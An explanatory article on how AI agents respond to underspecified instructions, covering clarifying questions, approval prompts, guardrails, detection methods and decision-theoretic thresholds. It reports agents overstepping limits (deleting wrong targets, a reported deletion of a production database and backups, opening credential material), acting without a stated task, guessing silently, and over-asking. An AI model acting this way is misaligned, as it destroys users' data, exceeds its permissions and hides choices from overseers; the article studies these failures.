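# Clarifying questions, deference and conservative defaults when AI agents face underspecified tasks

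## Underspecified tasks and the responses open to an agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching, running code, editing files, sending messages or spending money. People usually describe these tasks in ordinary language, which rarely specifies every detail. A task is underspecified when its wording and the available context do not settle what the agent should do. The agent can then ask the person it works for a question, ask for permission, state an assumption and proceed on it, take a milder step than the instruction suggests, stop, or choose an interpretation without telling anyone. This choice matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because a person reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens in the world, while an agent may have deleted a file before anyone looks.

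### Agents, harnesses and principals

Most present-day agents run on a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. To act, the model needs other software, called the harness, which supplies it with context and tools and runs the actions it proposes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in coding agents. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to another program, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model continues until the turn is complete. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) adds a guardrail that checks each proposed action before it runs. If the action seems to depart from what the user wanted, the guardrail can block it and ask the user for confirmation or clarification.

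The harness also determines how much a person sees. Its settings range from confirmation before every action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to full autonomy. How often an agent asks questions depends on the harness as well as the model. Ji and colleagues ran the same model, Codex-5.1-mini, in two harnesses on the same set of mostly underspecified instructions. It asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs under Codex, its developer's own harness, and in 10.5% under OpenCode. They suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user, but they did not test this.

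The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. This is usually the user who typed the request, but sometimes the developer who built the product around the model. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the users of those products. It distinguishes them from people whose interests the model should consider but whose instructions it need not follow, such as the other party in a negotiation. One principal's instructions may fill a gap in another's. For example, if a company deploys a filing assistant and tells it never to delete anything, users' vaguer requests leave the assistant less to decide.

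### Why instructions leave something open

She and colleagues call a request underspecified when the request and its context together do not single out the actions the user wants. They distinguish this from ambiguity, which is a property of the words. The words "Delete the draft" are clear, and they are a complete instruction when the user has one draft, but they leave open which draft to delete when the user has two.

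A gap of this kind also differs from a plain mistake. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent pays Daniel the money instead. That instruction was clear and the agent got it wrong. In another, the user tells the agent only to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it. The instruction allows paying, but it also allows rejecting the request or telling the user that it has arrived, and the agent had no grounds for assuming that the user wanted it paid.

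Users cannot avoid such gaps by taking more care. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants a business trip to London booked. The user specifies the dates, the departure airport and the district for the hotel. The assistant fills in the rest by proposing a $4,000 budget, non-stop flights and 24 hours to complete the bookings, and it invites corrections before it buys anything. To settle all of this beforehand, the user would have had to do much of the planning that the assistant was there to do.

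Some preferences go unstated even when a user describes the goal in full. Anthropic gives the example of a programmer who would not want the model to switch to another programming language but might not think to say so. Other gaps appear only during the work, when the agent encounters something its plan did not cover. Anthropic notes that an agent can close many of these by looking up the missing information, while the rest concern preference or intent, and only the user can settle them. The agent has to tell these two kinds of gap apart before it can decide what to do, and that is a problem in itself.

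### One instruction, six responses

Suppose a user who is short of disk space tells an agent with deletion rights to "remove the old backups". The agent finds two sets that count as old, snapshots of the user's current computer made more than a year ago and copies from a laptop the user has since replaced. Deleting either would free enough space. The agent has checked the folder names, file dates and earlier conversation, but none of these shows which set the user means.

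**Ask which set.** The agent asks whether the user means the snapshots or the laptop copies, and leaves both in place until the user answers. *AgentAbstain (2026)*, which tests whether agents know when not to act, counts asking as a proper response to an instruction such as "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. An agent also passes if it sets out the options for each reading.

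**Choose a set and seek approval.** The agent chooses the laptop copies, says it is about to delete them, and waits for the user to approve or refuse.

**The agent can state its assumption and proceed.** It tells the user that it takes "old backups" to mean the year-old snapshots, and deletes them. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write up the answer, classifies this behaviour separately from asking and from showing no sign of having noticed a gap. In that setting, a wrong assumption leaves the user with the wrong report, and they can request another. When the agent is deleting backups, stating the assumption helps only if the user reads it in time to stop the deletion or can still recover the files.

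**The agent can move a set to an archive** by transferring the laptop copies to an external drive or online storage. This frees the space, which an archive on the same disk would not do, and the user can bring the files back. A conservative default is a rule that an agent should take the least drastic or most easily reversed option when in doubt. Following it here leaves the user, who asked for removal, with an archive to look after and perhaps pay for.

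**Stop.** The agent deletes nothing and ends its turn, with or without an explanation. This protects the files just as a question would, but it gives the user nothing to answer, and the disk is still full. In the runs that Ji and colleagues recorded, agents refused outright at most 2.5% of the time for any combination of model and harness. More often, in 4.2% to 25.7% of runs, they stopped after an analysis, a plan or a trial run without asking anything. A language model classified these endings, and a human annotator agreed with it in 85 of 100 sampled cases. Ji and colleagues label the second kind of ending "defer", which is unfortunate because deference usually means leaving a decision to someone else and abiding by the answer, and these agents had not put any decision to the user.

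**Guess in silence.** The agent deletes one of the sets and reports that it has removed the old backups. The user won't learn that there was a choice to make unless the guess is wrong, and then only when they need the files. The report reads the same whether the agent never noticed the laptop copies or noticed them and didn't mention them. *AgentAbstain* therefore scores what the agent does, and an agent that carries out one interpretation without acknowledging the others does not count as holding back.

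Agents can combine these responses. In another example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. It then asks whether the user would like anything done differently. The instruction was fairly precise, but OpenAI's reason for caution is that a mistake would be hard to undo. Concern about consequences can therefore justify checking with the user even when the request is fairly clear.

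### Seeking information and seeking permission

A clarifying question, such as which set of files to delete, requests information that would settle an open choice. The user can give an answer the agent had not considered, such as both sets, neither, or only the files that also exist elsewhere. An approval prompt, such as asking permission to delete the laptop copies, asks the user to permit or refuse an action the agent has already chosen. Both interrupt the user, and developers often mention them together. OpenAI, for example, wants the user and assistant to agree in advance on when the assistant must pause "for clarification or approval".

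When a user says yes to an approval prompt, the agent learns only that the user accepts the action, not that the user had it in mind or knew of an alternative. Someone who reads "Delete the backups in this folder?" may well agree without realising that there is a second folder, and that the first holds the only copies of some photographs. The agent learns even less from a no, because the user might want the contents of the second folder deleted instead, or might no longer want to delete anything.

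Approval prompts and clarifying questions also differ in what triggers them. A harness can require approval before every deletion, whether or not the model has any doubt, so the prompt gives some protection even when the agent hasn't noticed that the task is underspecified. An agent can ask a useful clarifying question only if it has noticed that something needs clarifying.

### Weak and strong discretion

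In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished two kinds of discretion that bear on cases like this one. A sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol has weak discretion. He must judge who they are, but the order binds him and he can choose the wrong men. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men he likes, he has strong discretion, because the lieutenant has set no standard for choosing them. Others may still call his choice foolish or unfair, but they cannot say that he disobeyed.

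The instruction "Remove the old backups" could put an agent in either position. The user may have been thinking of the laptop copies, in which case there is a right answer, and the agent has to find it from the evidence at hand or by asking. Or the user may have forgotten that there were two sets. Then they have no wish that favours one over the other, and searching logs and messages won't reveal one. Asking this user calls for a new decision, rather than a report of what they already had in mind. But that doesn't mean the agent may choose, because the user never told it to pick whichever set it liked, as the lieutenant told the sergeant to pick whom he liked.

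Developers can narrow an agent's options in advance by supplying a standard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when neither user nor developer has stated a preference. With a default of archiving before deleting, the agent would know how to treat whichever set it picked but would still have to decide which set to pick. OpenAI concedes that written principles cannot anticipate every case.

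### Guessing too much and asking too much

An agent can go wrong by guessing when it should ask. Ji and colleagues gave agents 2,208 instructions for routine work on software systems, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They varied how clearly each instruction stated the action, the object and the reach of the consequences, and switched off all confirmations. Across five combinations of model and harness, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, or 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Among runs with an action, the share that affected a wrong target rose from 9.6% when the instruction named its object uniquely to 75.1% when it used the vaguest references, phrases like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. Two of the three models were small and the agents acted without human confirmation,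 so the figures do not predict how often a supervised agent built on a stronger model would err. Ji and colleagues also cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

The opposite mistake is over-asking, where an agent asks a question instead of acting even though the answer is worth less than the attention and delay involved. If one of the two sets were an empty folder, for example, asking about it would waste the user's time. Anthropic lists unnecessary check-ins and clarifying questions on simple tasks among the faults that make a model annoying and less useful. OpenAI notes that users who must confirm one trivial action after another may start confirming everything out of habit, including harmful actions.

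An agent can make both mistakes, and one that asks often may still ask at the wrong moments. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked in 44.5% of all runs, while DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode asked in 1.7%. The Claude agent did less damage overall because it acted far less often, but both agents overstepped in about 56% of the runs where they did act. According to *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with deliberate gaps in the instructions, current agents lack robust abilities to recognise that information is missing and to ask only when the answer is worth more than the interruption.

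## Recognising that a task leaves something open

The instruction to "remove the old backups" looks complete until the agent compares it with what is on the disk. Developers can build this comparison into the model or the harness. Most methods look for signs that a different action would fit the request equally well, or that the agent invented part of the action it is about to take.

### Comparing several plans for one request

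One check is to have the model plan the same task several times and see whether the plans agree. Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated runs on an unclear request can produce different plans. Suppose that over many runs of the backup request, 60% of the plans delete the laptop copies and 40% delete the snapshots. Two plans picked at random would then differ 48% of the time (1 − 0.6² − 0.4²), which suggests that the request doesn't make clear which to delete. The check has to compare the plans' effects, because two plans can use different commands to delete the same folder.

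Agreement among a model's plans is weaker evidence that a task is clear than disagreement is that it is ambiguous. A model that always treats the replaced device as the obsolete one would produce the same plan every time, even if the user meant the snapshots. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tests coding agents on incomplete bug reports, judges that training-free methods need few resources but handle ambiguity less robustly than training does.

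### Probabilities over missing arguments

An agent that calls tools must fill in named arguments, such as a date or a recipient, and it can assign a probability to each possible value. For "book me a flight to London on Friday", it might put 50% on Heathrow, 30% on Gatwick and 20% on Stansted, and 90% on this Friday and 10% on the next. If the airport and the date are independent, its best guess, Heathrow this Friday, has a 45% chance of being right, and most of the uncertainty is about the airport. Suri, Mathur and colleagues took this approach in *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2026).

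Unlike sampling whole plans, this method shows the agent where the gap is, but it covers only what the tool has an argument for. If a booking tool has no argument for "not before the board approves the trip", the agent has nowhere to record a doubt about approval.

### Conformal prediction

When a language model gives a probability of 90%, the figure is informative only if the model is right about nine times in ten in such cases, and it may not be. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to turn these probabilities into a list of options with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied it in KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model proposes next steps with a probability for each, and conformal prediction discards the unlikely ones. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise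 it asks a person for help.

The cut-off comes from calibration tasks, for which the developer already knows the right answer. Each task gets a score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the right option. With n tasks and an accepted error rate ε, the method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Suppose the developer accepts an error rate of 20% and has nine tasks, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.85. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the eighth score is 0.65, so the agent keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

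Suppose the model gives the laptop copies 0.48, the snapshots 0.40 and both sets together 0.12. Two options pass the cut-off, so the agent asks. If the user had written "remove the backups from my old machine", the figures might be 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and the agent would delete the laptop copies without asking. At an error rate of 10%, the method would take the ninth score, 0.85, and the cut-off would drop to 0.15. The snapshots, at 0.20, would then pass, and the agent would ask about this request too.

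The list is guaranteed to contain the right option in at least 80% of tasks on average, provided that new tasks come from the same mix as the calibration tasks. If people always answer its questions correctly, the agent then acts wrongly in at most 20% of all tasks. But an agent that acts without help in only half of its tasks could be wrong in 40% of those and still meet the guarantee. The model must also have included the right option among its proposals, which is easier for a robot choosing between bowls than for an agent writing shell commands in an unfamiliar project.

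### Tracing an action to its evidence

She and colleagues built a guardrail, ProvenanceGuard, that needs no calibration tasks. It borrows from provenance analysis, the practice of recording where data came from and how it was produced. For each part of a tool call, the guardrail looks for justifying evidence in the user's request, the tools' documentation and the results of earlier steps.

The guardrail first checks that the tool is relevant to a step that would advance the user's task. It then checks that the evidence supports each argument. For example, $1,700 passes if the user wrote that they owed two months' rent at $850 a month, but $300 fails if the user wrote $30. She and colleagues exempt arguments that the agent is meant to compose, such as the body of an email, from this check. Finally, the guardrail asks a language model whether more than one action would pass the same tests.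 It doesn't show the model the agent's proposed action, because seeing it might bias the model towards approval. If a second action would pass, the guardrail blocks the call, even when the evidence supports every argument.

She and her colleagues tried this on 148 recorded runs in which an agent had gone wrong, mostly on underspecified requests. Eleven language models, asked only to judge whether each action was aligned with the user's wishes, missed an average of 44.3% of these cases. One long prompt containing the provenance questions cut the miss rate to 14.7%, and the separate stages cut it to 2.1%. On a second benchmark with a broader mix of mistakes, the miss rate fell less, from 32.4% to 18.7%.

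ProvenanceGuard's effect on false alarms is less certain. It interrupted 14.5% of runs that had gone as the user wished, against 10.9% for the simple judge. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 34 such runs, and She and colleagues warn against reading much into it. The recordings also lacked the agents' plans, which the method needs as input, so GPT-5 reconstructed them.

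ProvenanceGuard also lets through tools that only read information, on the grounds that reading carries less risk. This leaves another gap, because an agent could open a file that the user wanted left unopened.

### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

Researchers usually test whether agents notice gaps on their own by removing information from complete tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) does this to half the tasks in two simulated environments. In WebShop, an online shop, it deletes words such as "black" or "leather" and keeps only the type of product and the price limit. In ALFWorld, a household described in text, it removes either the object or its destination, leaving instructions like "put a mug somewhere". The agent should ask for clarification only on the altered tasks. These tasks are labelled as needing clarification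 because the experimenter deleted something, but a real user who types "put a mug somewhere" may not mind where it goes.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used longer tasks. They started with 500 GitHub issues (reports of faults or requests for changes in a software project) that human reviewers had judged sufficiently specified. GPT-4o then rewrote each issue as a short summary that kept the terminology but dropped much of the detail. The agent received the full issue in one setting and only the summary in another. In the third, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full issue and the locations of the files to change. The simulated user answered only from that material and otherwise said that it didn't have the information.

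The study divides the agent's job into three steps, which are detecting that something is missing, asking questions to get it, and using the answers. When the prompt required questions, agents did the last two steps fairly well. Success rose by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full issues.

The models were much worse at detecting that information was missing. In a separate experiment, each model received either a full issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt said that it could ask if anything was unclear, a moderate one told it to check carefully that it had everything it needed, and a strong one said that asking was critical to success. The table gives the share of issues that each model handled correctly, by asking about a summary or by not asking about a full issue. A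 model that always asked, or never asked, would score about 50%.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |

Stronger prompts often changed how much a model asked without making it better at choosing when to ask. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, while Llama 3.1 questioned 95% of the complete issues under the moderate prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to question 81% of the summaries under the neutral prompt and only 9% under the moderate one, but it also began to question 24% of the complete issues. Only Claude Sonnet 4 under the strong prompt made fewer errors of both kinds than it had under the neutral one, and it still missed 18% of the summaries.

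These figures measure asking, which is not quite the same as noticing a gap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues looked only at the first three turns, so an agent that studied the code and asked later would count as having missed the gap. An agent that worked out the missing details and fixed the fault without help would also count as having missed it. But the summaries should have been easy to recognise as underspecified, because real underspecified issues contain more code, error messages and file references than these did. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better on this test.

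### Acting on a meaningless task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested newer models with an obvious gap. They took 400 moments from the middle of recorded tasks in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see its previous actions, its surroundings and the available actions. The prompt asked it to write out its thinking and then give either an action or a clarifying question. Each of five models produced ten responses to each situation, 20,000 in all.

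GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. The two smallest models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, did so in more than 91% of their responses in every environment. In ScienceWorld, agents could also display the task with a command, which the researchers counted as asking. This may partly explain GPT-5.6-Sol's lower figure there.

Whether the agent acted depended heavily on what it could see. Liu and colleagues separated situations that suggested a next step, such as holding an object in front of a closed cupboard, from those in which the agent still had to choose an object, a destination or a procedure. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when the next step was obvious and in 28.9% when it had to choose. It evidently could respond to the absence of a task, but it seldom did so when the situation suggested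 a next step.

Some models wrote that the task was missing and then carried on. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in WebShop, and for 920 of them its reasoning included a statement that it didn't know what the user required. A language model judge found that all 920 actions depended on details of the missing goal. In another run, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was not stated, reasoned that it must have selected grey curtains for a reason, and bought them.

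The reasoning about the curtains has some basis. Liu and colleagues removed every copy of the task description but left the agent's earlier steps in view, and those steps came from runs in which the agent knew the goal. An agent halfway through a purchase therefore has some evidence that someone wanted the product. But it cannot check whether the earlier choice was right, so that evidence is a poor basis for completing the purchase.

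Liu and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to this behaviour. They trained seven models on recorded demonstrations and tracked attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input. Overall, attention to the task description fell during training, while attention to the current surroundings rose. In most settings, the models also became more likely to repeat a recorded action after the researchers changed the task so that the action was wrong. In one case, a model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

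The proposed explanation is that a model can learn to predict a recorded purchase either by checking the product against the request or by learning that a purchase usually follows once every option has been selected. Both reproduce the demonstration, so training on demonstrations alone does little to favour the check. Penalising Qwen3-8B when its predictions became less sensitive to the task raised its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. Liu and colleagues say they have not fully explained why the shift in attention occurs.

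### Gaps in goals, context and constraints

Most real instructions omit only part of what the agent needs. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares different omissions within the same 48 practical tasks, such as compiling a report from logs or setting permissions on a directory. It distinguishes three kinds of information. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the material and operating details needed to produce it, and the constraints are the limits on what the agent may do. Each can be missing or ambiguous, with several reasonable readings.

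One task, for example, is to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal replaces the count with "a suitable summary", and the version with a missing goal names the file but gives no instruction for what to do with it. In a sales report task, the version with ambiguous context refers to "available" sources instead of the authoritative one, and the version with missing context omits both the guidance on sources and the instructions for submitting the result.

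Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, three times on every version of every task, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored task completion and compliance with the constraints separately, and counted a run as a success only if the agent did both. With full information, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs, complied in 98.7% and succeeded in 76.5%. The table shows the same measures for the six kinds of gap, and the share of runs in which the agent asked for information or permission.

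| Gap | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal counted as not completing the task. This explains only part of the low completion rate, because more than half of the runs with a missing goal neither asked nor finished, even assuming that no run did both. The rate of asking also varied by harness, averaging 8.5% to 10.7% in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw.

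To estimate how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average success rate of the same model and harness on the complete task. They left the other runs unchanged. This raised the estimated success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when a goal was missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing.

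The gain was small because few agents asked. In the runs where they did ask about a missing constraint, the substituted success rate was 64.8%. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user supplies everything the complete task contained, and it ignores any violation the agent committed before asking.

### Scoring an agent against a restriction nobody stated

The agents with a compliance rate of 4.7% had not received the rule they broke, so the figure does not show widespread disobedience. Huang and colleagues scored every version of a task against the constraints in the complete version. The complete version of a meeting-scheduling task forbids access to protected profiles and validation packets, and its description of one tool warns that the tool exposes credentials and is not needed. The version with a missing constraint removes the ban and describes the same tool as supplying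 the complete validation packet for the task. It also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful".

An agent that opens the packet in this version is following its instructions. As with Dworkin's strong discretion, it can choose badly without disobeying a standard, because no one has set one. It would be unfair to rank models by this score or to take it as evidence that they ignore limits. The score also doesn't show how often agents would exceed a limit that a user forgot to mention, since most users who forget to mention a limit don't also encourage the agent to exceed it.

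There is still a case for measuring the outcome, because a user whose credentials end up in a log suffers the same harm whether or not they had forbidden it. Some limits also hardly need stating, and a sensible assistant does not open password files it has no use for. But it can avoid them only if it has some indication of what they contain, and here the researchers had removed the warning.

The agent has a better chance of noticing that something is open in the version with an ambiguous constraint. In the scheduling task, this version still bans clearly secret material but tells the agent to decide whether it needs the readiness profile, so the agent has a standard to apply and a reason to hesitate. Across all the tasks, agents broke the constraints in more than half of the runs with an ambiguous constraint and asked in only 5.8%. This is better evidence that agents fail to notice what is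 open, although the tool descriptions in the scheduling task still presented the restricted material as part of completing the submission.

### Why missing constraints go unnoticed

Agents asked about missing constraints less often than about missing goals or context. The wording of the tests may have lowered the figure for constraints, but missing constraints are probably also harder to notice in general. An agent without a goal soon reaches a point where it doesn't know what to produce, and an agent without context has to search for it. With ambiguous context, agents used an average of 181,100 tokens, the units in which models process text, compared with 106,900 with full information. A missing constraint causes neither difficulty. Completion was 77.5% without the constraint and 77.0% with it, so an agent would have seen no sign in the progress of its work that anything was wrong.

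This fits what Liu and colleagues found in ALFWorld, where GPT-5.6-Sol almost always acted if its surroundings suggested a next step. It is also a problem for the detection methods, because they all examine the action the agent is considering, while the missing information concerns whether it should consider that action at all. If the user has forgotten to say that a folder is private, repeated plans may all open it, and the model may be almost certain of every argument in the call. A conformal set could then contain only the option to open the folder. ProvenanceGuard would not check the action at all if the tool only reads files, as the restricted tools in the scheduling task did.

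Huang and colleagues therefore advise users with little time to state constraints first, before the result they want or the material the agent will need. They also warn harness developers not to assume that the user permits an action just because it can run. The advice to users helps only with limits they can think of in advance, and they may not realise a limit needs stating until an agent has crossed it.

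## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

An agent that has noticed an open choice has to decide whether to ask the user about it. Under decision theory, it should ask when the expected benefit of acting on the answer, compared with taking the best action given its current beliefs, outweighs the burden of asking.

### The value of information

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this rule to agents built on language models. The agent starts with a probability for each thing the user might mean. It calculates the expected value of each action by averaging the value of the outcome across these meanings, weighted by their probabilities. The value of acting now is the highest of these expected values.

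The agent then works out the best action after each possible answer to a question, since an answer changes the probabilities and may change which action is best. It averages the values of these actions, weighting each by the probability of the answer, and subtracts the value of acting now. The agent should ask if this difference, called the value of information, exceeds the cost of the question.

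Dong and colleagues take the idea from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). In this theory, information is valuable only if it improves a decision. An agent may not know when the user bought the old laptop, but if the date wouldn't affect what it deletes, there is no point in asking.

The methods for detecting gaps mostly measure how unsure the agent is, and they ignore the consequences of a mistake. A conformal cut-off, for example, treats two requests alike if the model gives the same probabilities to their options, even when a mistake on one would destroy files and on the other would only look untidy.

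### The same belief with different stakes

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that "remove the old backups" means the laptop copies. Suppose also, for illustration, that deleting the right set is worth 10, deleting the wrong set is worth −200, leaving both sets in place is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 2.

Deleting the laptop copies is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −32. Asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8, because the answer lets the agent delete the right set. The agent should therefore ask, and if it couldn't, it should leave both sets alone. If p is the probability that the laptop copies are the right set, deleting them is worth 10p − 200(1 − p), which is more than asking is worth only when p is above 208/210, or about 0.99.

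Now suppose the agent is writing a summary of its work and is 80% sure which date format the user prefers. The right format is worth 10, and the wrong one is worth 3 because the user can still read the summary. Guessing is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6, while asking is still worth 8, so the agent should guess. Asking would be over-asking, even though the answer would improve the summary one time in five. It would be worthwhile only if the agent were less than 5/7 (about 71%) sure.

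In both cases, the gain from having an answer instead of guessing is the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by the difference in value between the right and wrong outcomes. For the backups this is 0.2 × 210 = 42, which is more than the 2 lost by asking. For the date format it is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, which is less. If the agent could also move the files to an archive, that might be better than either deleting them or asking.

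### Horvitz's two thresholds

Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, turned the same reasoning into thresholds that a program can check quickly. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research assistant for the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. Its classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half relevant to scheduling. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

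Horvitz plotted the expected value of doing nothing, asking and acting against the probability that the user wants the service, which gives three straight lines. Doing nothing is best when the user probably doesn't want the service, and acting is best when they almost certainly do. Asking can be best in between, because a needless question usually bothers the user less than a needless action. The points where the lines cross are the thresholds for asking and for acting.

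The backups example needs a small change to fit this scheme. Suppose the agent finds an old folder that the user didn't mention, and let p be the probability that the user wants it deleted. With the same values as before, the three options compare as follows.

| | User wants it gone | User wants to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 8 | −2 |
| Delete | 10 | −200 |

The agent should ask when p, its confidence that the user wants the folder deleted, is between 0.2 and 0.99. Below that range it should leave the folder alone, and above it, it should delete the folder. If the agent couldn't ask, it should delete above about 0.95, so being able to ask raises the confidence it needs before deleting. A larger penalty for asking narrows the range in which asking is best. At a penalty of about 9.5 the range disappears, and the agent should then either delete the folder or leave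 it alone.

The thresholds also change with the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the assistant doesn't provide a service they want, which lowers the threshold. LookOut had default values for the outcomes, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly.

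### Letting a language model do the calculation

LookOut had to judge a single goal, but an agent today may face many possible meanings of a request and many questions it could ask. Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate the probability of each meaning, predict how a user with that meaning in mind would answer, and re-estimate the probabilities after each imagined answer. To keep the calculation manageable, the agent can ask only yes-no or multiple-choice questions.

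The method was tested on guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The alternatives included asking no questions, asking a fixed number, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a cut-off. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

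The next table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the combined animal and disease tasks as the cost of a question rose. The competitor at each cost is the alternative that scored best after a search over its settings, so it had the benefit of hindsight.

| Price of a question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
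| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

With a penalty of 0.20 per question, the agent that followed the rule did worse than the best alternative, which was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities should not do worse on average, because it asks only when it expects the answer to help by more than the penalty. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

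The method can also undervalue questions because it considers them one at a time. Suppose the agent has two separate doubts about the backups, is 80% sure on each, and will delete the wrong thing if it is mistaken about either. After one answer it would be only 80% sure overall, so it would still leave the files alone. That answer is worth nothing by itself, so an agent that looks only one question ahead won't ask for it, even though the two answers together would be worth 10 and cost 4.

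### What makes up the cost of a question

The penalty of 2 in the example combines several drawbacks of asking. A notification interrupts the user even if they never reply. Reading the question and working out an answer takes effort. The task may also finish later because the agent has to wait, possibly with nothing else to do.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the burden of being interrupted from the burden of answering. In its model, the agent incurs one penalty when it submits a question, another when the person answers, and a further penalty for every period in which the task remains unfinished. If the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws the question, it still incurs the penalty for interrupting but saves the person the effort of answering. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative,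 also treats interruption and asking as separate burdens. An unrequested suggestion can interrupt a user without asking them anything.

Some costs of asking outlast the task. *LHAW* includes the loss of trust when an agent asks too many questions. People who face too many approval prompts may also stop reading them. Dong and colleagues add that a question can require the user to disclose something private, such as a medical symptom, which the user may not want to share even if answering would take only ten seconds.

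### Interruptions in experiments with people

Experiments on interruptions show that lost time is a poor measure of the burden on the person interrupted. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They seemed to make up for the interruptions by working faster, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. A developer who measured only speed and quality would have thought the interruptions harmless or even useful.

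Conard and Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, found instead that interruptions slowed people down. Among 110 undergraduates doing a jigsaw puzzle, those left alone were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. Those interrupted several times also felt more stress than those left alone.

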